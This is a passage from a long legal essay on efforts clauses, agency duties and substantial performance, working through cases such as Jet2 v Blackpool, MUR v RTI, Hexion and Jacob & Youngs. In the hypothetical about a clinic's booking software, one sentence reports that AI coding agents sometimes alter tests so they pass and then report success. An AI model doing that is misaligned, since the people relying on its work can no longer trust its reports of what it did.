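Moore-Bick, in the majority, held that the airport had to do all it reasonably could to help Jet2's business succeed and grow. Whether it could refuse to lose money depended on the contract. Early and late flights were essential to Jet2's business, so the parties would not have expected the airport to refuse them just because it lost money on each one. Longmore added that anyone who promises best endeavours should expect some expense, so cost cannot be a "trump card". But both judges thought that if it became clear Jet2 could never fly profitably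 from Blackpool, the airport would not have to keep losing money to support a failing business.

That limit depends on Jet2's profits, not the airport's. Suppose each late arrival costs the airport £5,000 and is worth £2,000 to Jet2. The flight reduces the joint surplus by £3,000, so Goetz and Scott's test would not require it. On Moore-Bick's reasoning, the airport probably still has to handle it, because Jet2's business is viable and late flights were part of the bargain. The airport could offer Jet2 £3,000 to give up each late flight, which would leave both better off.

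Lewison dissented because he thought the promise too vague to enforce. A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal interprets best endeavours obligation* (2012) reports that he asked whether a duty to "promote" Jet2's business would also entitle the airline to first pick of the take-off and landing slots. The letter does not cover this. He thought a court must consider everything the clause might demand, not only the demand that caused the lawsuit. He also thought that a contract that does not mention opening hours does not cover them, however important they are.

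Moore-Bick answered that a duty can bind even when nobody can define its limits in advance. This seems right for the flights in dispute, but Mackie's refusal to declare what the airport would owe for the rest of the contract gives Lewison some support. Mackie had warned that the case might prove "little more than a practice run for the next one". The Singapore Court of Appeal's *[2014] SGCA 16* (2014), which reviews the English cases at length, called Lewison's concerns sound and advised parties to specify both the objective and the criteria for judging effort.

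Longmore also thought that once the airport had accepted late flights for years, it had to justify a change. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012) finds this suggestion "perhaps, worrying". Such a rule would penalize generosity, since a promisor that did more than it owed in the first year might have to justify stopping in the fifth. Lewison objected that Longmore's approach came close to interpreting a contract by what the parties did after signing it, which English law does not allow.

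In other contracts, the promisor's finances matter much more. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Enron* (1997), the sellers and the buyer of North Sea gas had promised reasonable endeavours to agree on a date for the first deliveries. The English Court of Appeal held that the buyer could consider what each date would cost it. The Singapore judges reconciled the cases by asking whether the nature and terms of the contract show that the parties contemplated a financial sacrifice and, if so, how large. The test is sensible, but a promisor who has to decide tonight whether to keep the runway open can't use it to calculate how large a loss to accept.

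### Performance the contract did not call for

In 2024, the UK Supreme Court considered whether reasonable endeavours require a promisor to accept something slightly different from what the contract provides when doing so would solve a problem cheaply.

MUR, a shipowner, agreed to carry monthly cargoes of bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which would pay in US dollars. Under the contract's force majeure clause, an outside event excused MUR only if it could not be "overcome by reasonable endeavors from the Party affected". In April 2018 the US government imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which made timely dollar payments difficult. MUR suspended the shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros, which MUR's bank could convert on receipt, and to cover any loss this caused. MUR refused the offer.

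The arbitrators ruled for RTI, and a majority of the Court of Appeal eventually agreed, reasoning that accepting the offer would have "overcome" the problem because MUR would have ended up with the same dollars at no cost to itself. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to its official summary of *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the endeavours are meant to maintain performance under the contract's terms, not to alter them. MUR had a right to payment in dollars, and a party does not give up a valuable right unless the contract makes that clear.

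The lower court's result looks fairer on these facts, since RTI had offered to remove every disadvantage. The best argument for the Supreme Court's rule is certainty, because a shipowner only has to read the contract. Under RTI's approach, it would have to work out whether a substitute achieved the same result without harming it, perhaps with a vessel waiting to load. The Delaware Supreme Court was similarly strict when it refused to accept one FDA approval route in place of another for J&J's first milestone.

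The rule still leaves room for effort within the contract's terms. Suppose RTI could have sent dollars on time through a different bank, but only if MUR opened an account there. Opening the account would probably count as a reasonable endeavour, because MUR would then receive exactly the payment it had been promised. Under the ruling, MUR was also free to accept the euros and keep the ships moving.

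### Law and authority

An effort duty does not permit unlawful acts. A distributor that has promised best efforts to sell surgical instruments doesn't have to bribe a hospital's purchasing manager, even if a bribe is the surest way to win the order, and the promise would be no defence if it did. The Singapore judges read two English cases as allowing a promisor to respect duties it already owes to others. This matters most when the conflict is less obvious than it is with bribery. Suppose a company's directors promise best endeavours to persuade shareholders to approve a sale, and then come to think the price is too low. They may have to call the meeting and circulate the papers, but they do not have to tell the shareholders that the price is good.

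Someone who acts on another's behalf has further limits. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006), which sets out the common-law rules for agents, an agent is "subject to the principal's right of control" (quoted in Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). Most parties who promise efforts in a contract are not agents in this sense. Blackpool Airport, for example, ran its own business, and Jet2 could hold it to the contract but could not give it orders.

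Four sections of the Restatement govern how an agent works. Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances, and an agent who claims special skill must meet the standard of people who have that skill. Section 8.09 requires the agent to act only within its actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.10 requires the agent to act reasonably and avoid conduct likely to damage the principal's enterprise. Section 8.11 requires reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties, unless doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else.

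Section 8.08 obliges the agent looking for a conference venue to check that the main room is large enough. Section 8.11 obliges it to tell the principal that the hotel plans building work that week. Section 8.10 would forbid it to threaten hotels with bad reviews in the principal's name to get a discount.

Authority is harder to apply. Suppose the ideal hotel will hold its last free date only if the agent pays a deposit within the hour, and the principal is on a flight. Under the Restatement, authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, including acts incidental to the task. An agent told to "book a venue" could reasonably pay a customary deposit unless it had also been told to ask first. In that case it could not pay, even though it might lose the hotel by waiting. An instruction to use "best efforts" would not change that, because it only requires the agent to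 work hard within its existing authority.

### Obstacles and giving up

A promisor doesn't have to do things that are bound to fail. English judges have required only steps with a "real" or "significant" prospect of success. "Significant" comes from *The Talisman* (1989), a case about a fishing boat that sank after taking on water. The insurer refused to pay because the owner had not closed certain valves or sent a mayday call. The House of Lords asked what an ordinarily competent skipper would have done, and whether one would have seen that closing the valves offered a significant prospect of saving the boat.

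The Singapore judges added that a promisor must weigh a step's chance of success against its burden. The promisor should try a step that is unlikely to work if the burden is minimal, as with a mayday call, but can decline a promising step that would put lives at risk, such as sending a crewman into a flooding engine room.

An insuperable obstacle ends the duty, even if the promisor has neglected other obstacles that it could have removed. In *Yewbelle*, the seller of a London site had promised to use all reasonable endeavours to reach a planning agreement with the local authority. Part of the land covered by the agreement turned out to belong to a third party, who would not take part without a substantial payment. The Court of Appeal held that the seller did not have to pay it and could therefore stop working on the other obstacles. The third party's demand counted as insuperable only because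 the seller's duty to spend money was limited. A seller who had promised to proceed whatever the difficulty would have had to pay.

A promisor can also be wrong about an obstacle, so it may have to consult the other side before giving up. The leading American example is *Hexion v. Huntsman*, a 2008 Delaware decision. Hexion, a chemicals company owned by the private equity firm Apollo, agreed in July 2007 to buy its rival Huntsman. To outbid another buyer, it offered unusually generous terms, according to Perkins Coie's *Hexion v Huntsman*. It promised "reasonable best efforts" to obtain the financing and could not withdraw if the financing fell through.

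Huntsman then reported several disappointing quarters. Without telling Huntsman, Hexion obtained an outside opinion that the combined company would be insolvent, which threatened the bank loans. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Requires Apollo-Backed Hexion to Fulfill Its Contractual Duty to Buy Hunstman* (2008) recounts that Huntsman first learned of the opinion when Hexion attached it to a lawsuit, which also alerted the banks to it.

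Judge Lamb held that Hexion had to take any act that was "both commercially reasonable and advisable" to make the financing more likely. As Mondaq's *Hexion v Huntsman* explains, Hexion broke that promise by not approaching Huntsman's management about ways to solve the solvency problem and by acting to "scuttle" the loans. Because the breach was knowing and intentional, a $325 million cap on damages did not apply.

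Hexion's silence was easy to condemn because it wanted to get out of the deal, but a Scottish judge, Lord Glennie, gave a reason for consulting that also applies to honest promisors. In *EDI v. National Car Parks* (2011), he wrote that a party "cannot just sit back" and say it could do no more when the other side might have suggested a further step. The Singapore judges agreed but did not require consultation in every case, since there would be little point in asking a promisee that plainly had no information or influence to offer. After *MUR*, a promisor that asks for suggestions does not have to accept one that would change the contract.

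Before declaring a goal out of reach, a careful promisor should identify the obstacle, try the steps that have a real chance of working at a reasonable cost, and tell the promisee about the problem while there is still time to act. It should also keep records, because under the Singapore guidelines, once the promisee identifies a step the promisor could have taken, the promisor ordinarily has to show that it took the step, that the step was not reasonably required, or that the step would certainly have failed.

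Missing a deadline doesn't usually end the duty to try. In the Singapore case, KS Energy had promised to use all reasonable endeavours to have an oil-well servicing rig built and delivered by 9 September 2006. The judges called that date the upper limit of its obligations, because the company did not have to try harder than was needed to meet it. If a readily available part took three months to deliver and install, the company would have had little reason to worry if the builder hadn't ordered it by the end of March. By the end of May, the order would have been extremely urgent. After 9 September, the company still had to try to finish within a reasonable time.

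### Minimum and ceiling

The limits on cost, substitutes and hopeless steps allow a promisor to stop but do not require it to. Blackpool Airport could have stayed open all night at a loss, and KS Energy could have finished the rig in April, without breaking their efforts clauses. The "upper limit" in the Singapore case is therefore only the most the promisee can demand. If the same is true of efforts clauses generally, they set a minimum, and any maximum has to come from another source.

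| Going further than the duty requires | What forbids it? |
|---|---|
| The airport stays open at a loss for a route that will never pay | Nothing |
| MUR accepts euros | Nothing in the contract |
| The skipper risks the crew's lives to save the boat | His duties to the crew |
| The distributor bribes a purchasing manager | Criminal law |
| The agent pays a deposit after being told to ask first | The principal's instruction and section 8.09 |

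The one real exception is that a promisor can break an efforts clause by working hard in a way that harms the goal. In *Hospital Products v. United States Surgical* (1984), Chief Justice Gibbs of Australia said that a duty to use best efforts to sell a product includes a duty not to damage its market deliberately. J&J's contest between two robots was also strenuous work that set back the milestones. But an efforts clause does not protect anything outside its goal, such as the promisee's other projects or neighbours kept awake by the work.

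Contract drafting also suggests that an efforts clause is a poor way to limit what a promisor does. According to Mondaq's *M&A Development*, Hexion's contract paired its promise to try with a separate ban on any action that might frustrate the financing. The Uniform Commercial Code similarly uses a separate rule to stop a buyer from demanding a disproportionate quantity of goods. A&O Shearman advises drafters to add time limits, spending limits and a statement of what the promisor must not do. The wording of these limits matters, because "the agent need not spend more than £5,000" allows the agent to stop at £5,000 but doesn't require it to, as "must not" would.

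Agency law sets a better upper limit, but mainly on the kind of action an agent takes rather than the amount. A venue agent that calls every hotel in the country has broken no law and may have stayed within its authority. If the calls are free and polite, they probably don't damage the principal's enterprise either. The principal could complain under section 8.08 that a competent agent would have finished sooner, but that complaint is about delay, and a faster agent could make the same thousand calls in an afternoon. Courts have rarely had to consider such a case because a human agent would get tired and stop long before finishing the list.

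## Substantial performance and when work counts as done

An efforts clause gives an agent no test for when a job is finished, but contract law has one for promises of a result. Under the doctrine of substantial performance, if a builder's work has only minor defects, the owner must pay the price, less an allowance for those defects.

### All or nothing

Without the doctrine, a promisor who falls slightly short can lose all payment. In *Cutter v. Powell*, an English case from 1795, a ship's second mate was to receive 30 guineas if he did his duty from Jamaica to Liverpool. He died during the voyage, and his widow recovered nothing for the weeks he had worked. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia's *Entire Contracts and the Rule in Cutter v Powell* (1986) calls this kind of agreement an entire contract, in which one party must complete its side before the other owes anything. Courts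 applied the rule without asking how much the other side had gained from the unfinished work or whether the shortfall had hurt anyone.

Another sailor signed on from Altona to London and back, and agreed not to ask for wages until the voyage ended. In London the master stopped feeding the crew and told them to go ashore, because plenty of their countrymen would work the return trip for food alone. The sailor went, refused a later order to come back, and lost his claim to wages. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia called the court's decision "quite unreasonable".

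The rule is especially hard on builders, who can't take a house back. If one missing door handle allowed an owner to withhold the last £20,000 of the price, the owner would keep both the house and the money. But owners need some power to withhold payment. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a collection of cases and rules for law students, begins with the remark that self-help is "typically vastly cheaper than a lawsuit". If owners always had to pay in full and then sue over defects, they would often not bother to sue, and builders who knew this would have less reason to avoid defects.

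### The wrong brand of pipe

The leading American case is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921). Jacob & Youngs built a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. Work ended in June 1914, and Kent moved in. The specifications called for wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture", but in March 1915 Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. His architect told the builder to redo the plumbing. Most of the pipe was inside the walls by then, so replacing it would have meant demolishing substantial parts of the house. The builder refused and sued for the unpaid balance of $3,483.46, about 4.5 per cent of the price.

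The trial judge excluded evidence that the other pipe was just as good and directed a verdict for Kent. New York's highest court ruled for the builder, four to three. Cardozo, who had written the opinion in *Wood v. Lucy* four years earlier, wrote for the majority. He accepted that the builder had broken its promise. But he reasoned that a substantial departure from a promise can release the other side from paying, while a departure from the same promise that is "both trivial and innocent" can lead only to damages.

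Cardozo would have a judge decide whether a departure from the contract is important or trivial by weighing the purpose of the requirement, the wish behind it, the builder's excuse for departing from it, and the cruelty of insisting on it. He thought no formula could settle the question. He also denied that builders have a general licence to install whatever they consider "just as good".

Cardozo also changed the measure of damages, because winning on that point would have helped the builder little if he then owed Kent the cost of tearing out the walls. An owner can normally claim the cost of fixing a defect, but not when that cost is "grossly and unfairly out of proportion to the good to be attained". The owner then receives only the difference in value, which in Kent's case was "nominal or nothing". Cardozo compared the case to a foundation built of New Hampshire granite when the contract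 called for Vermont granite of the same quality, a mistake that should not oblige anyone to pay for pulling down the building.

McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the builder had been grossly careless. When the first 1,000 feet of pipe arrived, the builder's superintendent reminded the plumbing foreman that it had to be Reading pipe, and the two men checked the delivery. After that, the foreman ordered pipe by the foot without naming a maker, and nobody checked the deliveries. The house needed between 2,000 and 2,500 feet. When the plumbers later uncovered about 900 feet in the cellar and attic, only 70 feet was Reading pipe.

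McLaughlin also thought Kent's reasons for choosing Reading pipe were irrelevant. Even if the choice was "a mere whim", Kent had contracted for it. McLaughlin quoted an older case in which the court said that a builder may not replace a plain Doric column with a more costly Corinthian one.

Cardozo answered that an owner who cares that much can write the contract so that payment depends on every detail. But Kent's contract already went some way towards that. The final payment depended on a certificate that the architect had refused to give, and a separate clause required the builder to replace defective work. When Kent asked the court to reconsider because of that clause, the judges replied that the promise to replace was also "independent and collateral" if the defect was trivial and innocent, according to Counsel Stack's *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921). An owner could fairly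 ask what wording would have been enough. The result was sensible given that the installed pipe was equally good, but it is harder to defend as what the two parties had agreed.

### What makes a defect serious

Section 241 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of the common law, lists five circumstances to weigh when deciding whether a failure to perform is material, meaning serious enough to let the other party withhold its own performance.

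| Circumstance | Kent's pipe |
|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses | Little or none, if the pipe was equally good |
| How well compensation can make up for the loss | Well, unless Kent had a personal reason for wanting Reading pipe |
| How much the party that failed stands to forfeit | $3,483.46, for work it can't take back |
| How likely that party is to cure the failure | Very unlikely, since it had refused |
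| How far it acted in good faith and dealt fairly | An honest mistake to Cardozo, gross neglect to McLaughlin |

One of the official illustrations closely follows the facts of Kent's house, and the builder wins there too, even though it will never replace the pipe. No single circumstance decides whether a failure is material. The official comments, which Open Casebook reprints, also reject any simple rule based on the ratio of the loss to the price. Structural defects count heavily. A failure late in the job is less likely to be material than an early one, because the builder has by then put more into the work and has more to lose.

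Because the test is so loose, withholding payment is risky. In a Michigan case, a dry-cleaning business rented a neon sign and stopped paying when the sign company was slow to clean off a tomato someone had thrown at it. The court held that the delay was not a material breach, so the business was wrong to stop paying. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* includes the judge's warning that deciding on one's own that a breach is material is "fraught with peril". The law firm Faegre Drinker describes a similar limit in building projects, where an owner ordinarily loses the right to terminate the contract once the work reaches substantial completion.

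A promisor that has not substantially performed may still earn part of the price if the contract divides into parts with matching payments. In an example from section 240 of the Restatement, a motel orders ten advertising signs for $1,600 a year, eight small ones at $100 each and two large ones at $400 each. The sign maker puts up only seven small signs and one large one. If the missing signs barely weaken the effect of the others, it earns $1,100 a year, less damages. But if the signs form a countdown that begins "10 more miles", the gaps spoil the series, and the sign maker earns nothing under the contract.

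### Where courts have drawn the line

In two English cases, the cost of repair seems at first to decide whether work counts as done. In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), a decorator had agreed to decorate and furnish a flat for £750. A bookcase and a wardrobe had faults that would cost £55 to fix, and the owner refused to pay the outstanding £350. The Court of Appeal made him pay it, less the cost of the repairs. In a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, Denning, one of the judges, said that courts "lean against" reading a contract so that a few defects deprive the contractor of all payment.

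Twenty years later, the same court ruled against a heating engineer who had installed a central heating system for £560. The trial judge had deducted the £174 that repairs would cost, but the Court of Appeal awarded nothing for the installation. According to isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva*, the court considered the nature of the defects and the cost of repairs as a proportion of the price. The system did not heat the house adequately, its fumes made the living rooms uncomfortable, and no slight amendment would fix it.

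The decision left the householder much better off than if the engineer had done the job properly. He could spend £174 on repairs and have a working system for less than a third of the price. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia describes a fairer rule that the English Law Commission proposed. Someone who had done part of the work would be paid what it was worth to the other party, up to a proportionate share of the price and subject to a deduction for losses. The proposal never became English law. In the United States, the Restatement allows a similar claim when the benefit from the work exceeds the loss that the breach caused.

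Two American cases make a percentage test look much less plausible. In *Plante v. Jacobs* (1960), a Wisconsin couple had agreed to pay $26,765 for a house based on a stock floor plan. After they had paid $20,000, they fell out with the builder, who stopped work without installing the kitchen cabinets or gutters. He had also misplaced a wall, which made the living room more than a foot too narrow. The couple argued that full compliance would cost 25 to 30 per cent of the price. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still found substantial performance, because the house met the essential purpose of the contract. The couple received an allowance for the missing items and smaller repairs, but nothing for the wall, which would have cost about $4,000 to move, because valuers testified that the narrower room did not affect the market price.

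In *O.W. Grun Roofing v. Cope* (1975), a Texas homeowner had ordered a $648 roof with shingles in a colour called "russet glow". The finished roof was sound but streaky, and the firm's replacement shingles did not match. Only a new roof would have given her a uniform colour. The appeals court upheld a verdict that the firm had not substantially performed. The homeowner owed nothing and received $122.60, the amount by which a proper roof would cost more than the contract price.

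| Case | Contract price | Cost of putting it right | Share of price | Did the promisor earn the price, less an allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hoenig* | £750 | £55 | 7% | Yes |
| *Bolton* | £560 | £174 | 31% | No |
| *Plante* | $26,765 | About $6,700 to $8,000, on the owners' estimate | 25–30% | Yes |
| *Grun* | $648 | $770.60 | 119% | No |

*Plante* and *Bolton* involved similar percentages but had opposite outcomes. The purpose of the work explains the difference better than the percentages do. A family can live in a house with a narrow living room, but a heating system that leaves the house cold has failed at its only purpose.

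*Grun* is harder to explain this way, since a streaky roof still keeps out rain. Cardozo had suggested that substitutes matter more in "fields of art" than in "mere utility", and the homeowner had chosen a colour that everyone in the street would see. But people also care about the size of their living rooms, so that distinction doesn't fully explain the different results. Part of the difference may be that the roofer stood to lose $648 and the house builder up to ten times as much. Another part is that both appeals courts left the trial court's finding of fact in place, so a different jury might have let the roofer keep his money.

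The promisor also has to prove that the defect is minor. In *Dearstine v. Dunckel* (Counsel Stack), a later New York decision, a builder installed the wrong kind of boiler. It worked badly, and the builder did not explain the change. The court cited *Jacob & Youngs* and ruled for the owners, holding that they had not accepted the work merely by moving in.

### When a small defect is enough

Cardozo did not extend his rule to builders who deliberately depart from the contract, writing that "The willful transgressor must accept the penalty of his transgression." Otherwise a builder could install cheaper pipe on purpose, pay damages that were "nominal or nothing", and keep the saving.

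The Restatement is less strict. In one illustration, a builder completes a $250,000 supermarket except for a compressor cover, which he refuses to build because he is angry about an unrelated deal. Another builder could supply the cover for $300. The owner still has to pay the outstanding $40,000, less damages. The builder's spite counts against him under the good-faith factor, but not enough to make him forfeit such a large sum over a minor defect.

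Express conditions are a firmer exception to the substantial performance rule. Suppose a merchant agrees to charter a ship "on condition that" it reaches New York ready for loading by 1 March, and it arrives on 2 March. The merchant can refuse to load it, even if the delay did no harm. J&J's first 510(k) milestone was such a condition. Open Casebook's *Conditions and Substantial Performance* includes an early Massachusetts case about oil shipments in which the chief justice ruled that a vessel had "arrived" in time only if it had anchored or moored before midnight on 1 October.

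Whether a deadline is a condition depends heavily on the wording. The words "conditional on" a deed arriving by 1 February make the deadline a condition, but a printed "time is of the essence" clause may not. Courts can excuse a condition to avoid forfeiture, or because the other party acted in bad faith to stop it being met, for example by colluding with the architect who had to certify the work.

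Parties can also make payment depend on the customer's satisfaction. Open Casebook's *Performance and Breach* covers a dispute over the siding on a General Motors building, in which the judge explained that most courts ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, where that test is practicable. A minority let the customer reject the work for any honest reason, however unreasonable.

American law starts from the opposite presumption for goods. The perfect tender rule, in section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, lets a buyer reject goods that "fail in any respect to conform to the contract". The buyer can also accept everything, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest. One reason for the difference is that a seller can usually resell rejected goods, whereas a builder can't remove the pipes from Kent's walls.

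The code softens the rule in several ways. Section 2-508 gives the seller a right to cure, which is a right to replace or correct a faulty delivery, sometimes even after the deadline. A buyer that has accepted the goods must pay the contract rate and can return them only if the defect substantially impairs their value to the buyer. The same test determines whether a buyer can cancel a whole series of deliveries over one bad instalment. The rule is therefore strict mainly at the moment of delivery, when fixing a problem is usually cheapest.

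### Grading the product and grading the effort

DiMatteo and colleagues think courts covertly reward effort when they apply substantial performance. On their account, the builder has used "all expected effort" but fallen short of a perfect result, and courts recognize that effort by making the owner pay. They add that a court "would likely" ask whether the promisor had used best efforts, but they cite no case in which a court did so.

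The decided cases fit this claim poorly. In *Jacob & Youngs*, nobody on the builder's side checked more than half of the pipe, and the builder won. The heating engineer in *Bolton* lost because the house was cold, and the judges did not need to find that he had been lazy. The supermarket builder made no effort on the compressor cover and would still be paid.

Courts do consider honesty. Cardozo asked whether the mistake was innocent, McLaughlin wrote that much depends on the contractor's good faith, and section 241 lists good faith as a factor. Honesty and diligence differ, as Farnsworth argued about best efforts. But effort can be evidence of honesty, since a builder who inspected every delivery is unlikely to have substituted cheap pipe on purpose. Effort can also matter after a defect is found, because a promisor who is working hard on a repair is more likely to cure the failure. These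 two points support a narrower claim than the one DiMatteo and colleagues make. Testing their claim would require comparing cases in which the defects were similar and the promisors were all honest but not equally diligent.

Courts judge substantial performance by the result, and compliance with an efforts clause by how hard the party tried. A builder who promised a house has earned the price if the house is sound, even if the builder took little care and got lucky.

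The doctrine also differs from a satisficer's threshold. A satisficer may aim for 93 per cent if that is the threshold. Cardozo wrote that courts never treat less than full performance as fulfilling a promise, so a builder who falls slightly short is still in breach and owes compensation. DiMatteo and colleagues are wrong to write that there is "no breach" once performance is substantial. A builder who deliberately stopped at 93 per cent because judges had accepted that figure in *Hoenig* would risk losing the leniency those judges showed.

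### Ninety-seven requirements out of a hundred

Suppose a clinic hires a developer to build an online booking system for £20,000. The contract lists 100 requirements and makes none of them an express condition. After the clinic has paid £16,000, the developer delivers a system that meets 97 of the requirements. If a court treats the software as goods, as American courts sometimes do, the clinic could reject the system over any of the three failures, subject to the developer's right to cure. If the contract is for services, the outcome depends on which three requirements are unmet and why.

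In the first version, the three requirements name particular software libraries for displaying calendars, charts and dates. The developer overlooked the names and used equivalents that work just as well. Changing them now would mean rebuilding much of the system, at a cost of £5,000. As with the pipe in Kent's house, the clinic owes the remaining £4,000, less any loss in value. That loss may be zero, but it would be real if the clinic had chosen those libraries because its own staff knew how to maintain them.

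In the second version, the missing requirements are to reserve a slot when a patient selects it, to refuse a second booking for the same slot, and to warn staff about clashes. The system double-books patients, so the clinic can't use it, and the other 97 features are of little use. The developer has not substantially performed, even if it worked as hard as in the first version. But if the repair would take an afternoon, the clinic should let the developer make it, because a failure that is easy to cure is less likely to be material. If the developer had promised only reasonable efforts to build the system, the double bookings alone would not prove a breach.

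In the third version, text reminders fail for the few patients with foreign phone numbers, which breaks three minor requirements. The fault would cost £300 to fix. The developer knows about it but alters the tests so that they pass, and reports that the system meets all 100 requirements. Under Cardozo's rule, the developer loses the final payment for deliberately concealing the fault. AI coding agents sometimes alter tests and report success in the same way.

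Section 241 makes that result likely but not certain. The defect amounts to 1.5 per cent of the price, and the supermarket builder recovered despite a deliberate omission. But that builder hid nothing, so the owner could see what was missing and pay someone else to supply it. The clinic can no longer rely on the developer's report for the 97 requirements the system meets, and rechecking them all could cost far more than £300.

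## Why effort terms are left vague, and who fills the gap

The clinic could list 100 requirements for its booking system because it knew what the finished software had to do. But it would have struggled to list everything the developer had to do, such as how many hours to spend on testing or when to give up on a difficult feature. A contract can deal with such questions by rule or by standard. A rule fixes the required conduct in advance ("test every page on three browsers"), while a standard leaves someone to judge the conduct in context ("test with reasonable care").

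Efforts clauses are standards, and companies with expensive lawyers use them often. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) cites Adams's count of contracts filed by American public companies, in which 627 contracts used "best efforts" and 425 used "commercially reasonable efforts."

Some economists find this puzzling, because a court can't observe how hard anyone worked. Alan Schwartz examined litigated best-efforts cases and concluded that courts generally let a distributor supply "any quantity of effort above zero." Under that rule, the clause would be nearly worthless, and a seller would do better to demand a sales target. But Falstaff and J&J both lost their cases even though they had made some effort.

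### Paying now or paying later

Scott and Triantis explain vague terms as a way to postpone costs. A precise term is expensive at the front end because the parties have to foresee what might happen and agree on what each of them should do about it. They can save on drafting by using a vague term, but then they face high back-end costs if a dispute goes to court. They avoid those costs if no dispute arises, and can avoid much of them by settling if one does.

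Suppose a manufacturer and a distributor could spend 100 on drafting a term that lists the required shop visits, advertising and staff. Assume for simplicity that this precise term never leads to a dispute. Writing "reasonable efforts" instead costs 10 but carries a 5 per cent chance of a dispute costing 1,000. The vague term's expected cost is 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60, which is less than 100. The precise term is cheaper if the chance of a dispute exceeds 9 per cent, because at 9 per cent the vague term's expected cost is 10 + 0.09 × 1,000 = 100.

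The break-even chance rises if the dispute is years away. *Rational Contract Design* (Thomas, 2023) includes predicted dates and discount rates in the calculation. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a dispute that will cost 1,000 in five years is equivalent to a cost of about 621 today, and the break-even chance rises to 14.5 per cent.

Reusing a contract strengthens the case for replacing a vague effort term with a specific rule. A franchisor that signs the same contract with 200 franchisees pays for the drafting once but risks 200 disputes. If one rule suits them all, it is cheaper than the vague term as long as at least about one contract in 2,200 leads to a dispute. According to Scott and Triantis, some franchisors write such rules, requiring each franchisee to match the sales of similar outlets.

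The parties can also keep the standard and add a yardstick and a spending limit. Suppose this costs 30 to draft and cuts the cost of a dispute to 400, because they have less to argue about.

| Term | Drafting cost | Cost of a dispute | Expected cost at 5% | Cheapest if the chance of a dispute is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable efforts" alone | 10 | 1,000 | 60 | Below 3.3% |
| "Reasonable efforts" with a yardstick and a limit | 30 | 400 | 50 | 3.3% to 17.5% |
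| Detailed list of tasks | 100 | No disputes assumed | 100 | Above 17.5% |

The calculation still understates the cost of the detailed list, because it ignores the chance that a rule turns out to be wrong. A distributor that must visit 40 shops a month will waste its time if the customers move online. A 10 per cent chance of a mistake costing 300 would add 30 to the expected cost of the list, which would then be cheaper than the bare standard only if the chance of a dispute were above 12 per cent.

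### Who should choose the yardstick

Vague wording also leaves the court to decide what counts as performance. In an example from Scott and Triantis, a seller promises a widget weighing ten pounds. If the parties go to court over the weight, the court only has to decide whose evidence to believe. If the seller instead promises a widget of "merchantable quality", the court must first decide whether weight matters. Similarly, a judge applying an efforts clause must decide whether shop visits or advertising are a good measure of effort before hearing how many visits the distributor made.

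The parties know their business better than a judge, and when they sign, both gain from choosing a sensible measure. By the time of a dispute they know even more, but each will argue for the measure that favours it. The judge is neutral and knows how events turned out. Scott and Triantis therefore expect contracts to use rules where the parties' private knowledge matters most, and standards where the right measure depends on future events.

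*Bloor* is Scott and Triantis's main example. In 1972 Falstaff and the seller would have found it hard to predict which brewers would be comparable to Ballantine in 1976. Brieant could look back and pick Rheingold and Schaefer, whose sales figures were easy to get. Scott and Triantis present those sales as the court's measure of best efforts, but Friendly accepted them only as an estimate of damages.

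A judge's hindsight helps the promisor only if the promisor can predict what the judge will look at. A distributor that can watch its rivals' sales every month can roughly predict what a court will expect. But a distributor that must build a warehouse before anyone knows the size of the market has to guess, and the judge will assess that guess using information the distributor never had.

Rules, by contrast, can fail when circumstances change. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), the parties had tied the price of jet fuel to a crude oil price listed in a trade publication. After the oil crisis, government regulation kept the listed price from following the market, and the court refused to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis point out that the parties could have added "any other appropriate index", which would have given them a rule for ordinary times and a standard for when the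 rule broke down. Auris's shareholders needed similar wording in their contract when the FDA closed the 510(k) route.

Uncertainty about what a court will decide can also distort how hard people work. In another of the article's examples, a contract requires an agent to invest $60 in a venture, but the agent would invest only $30 if left alone. If the court's findings bear no relation to the actual investment, the agent gains nothing by investing more and stays at $30. If the court is usually close but sometimes wrong, the agent may invest more than $60 as a safety margin, even though the extra money doesn't do the venture enough good to justify it. Vague effort terms can therefore produce too much effort as well as too little, particularly because a promisor is liable for doing too little but seldom for doing too much.

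### Courts that refuse to choose

Parties can leave a court to decide how to measure effort only if the court is willing to do so. In the New York Appellate Division's *Mocca Lounge, Inc. v. Misak* (1983), a tavern owner sued buyers who had agreed to purchase the business. The court held that a best-efforts clause can be enforced only if there is a clear set of guidelines for measuring the efforts. It found no objective criteria, stated or implied, and the seller lost.

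In *Pinnacle Books v. Harlequin*, which Trans-Lex reprints, the clause required two parties to use best efforts to reach a further agreement. The court applied the same requirement and refused to enforce it. Effort in negotiation is particularly hard to measure, since a party that rejects an offer may be idle, stubborn or right about the price. Some Illinois decisions go further. Fishman and Charette (2013), in *Drafting a Better Best Efforts Clause*, quote a 1971 ruling that best efforts is "too indefinite and uncertain to be an enforceable standard." (The federal judge in *Autotech*, also in Illinois, nevertheless applied such a clause in 2008.)

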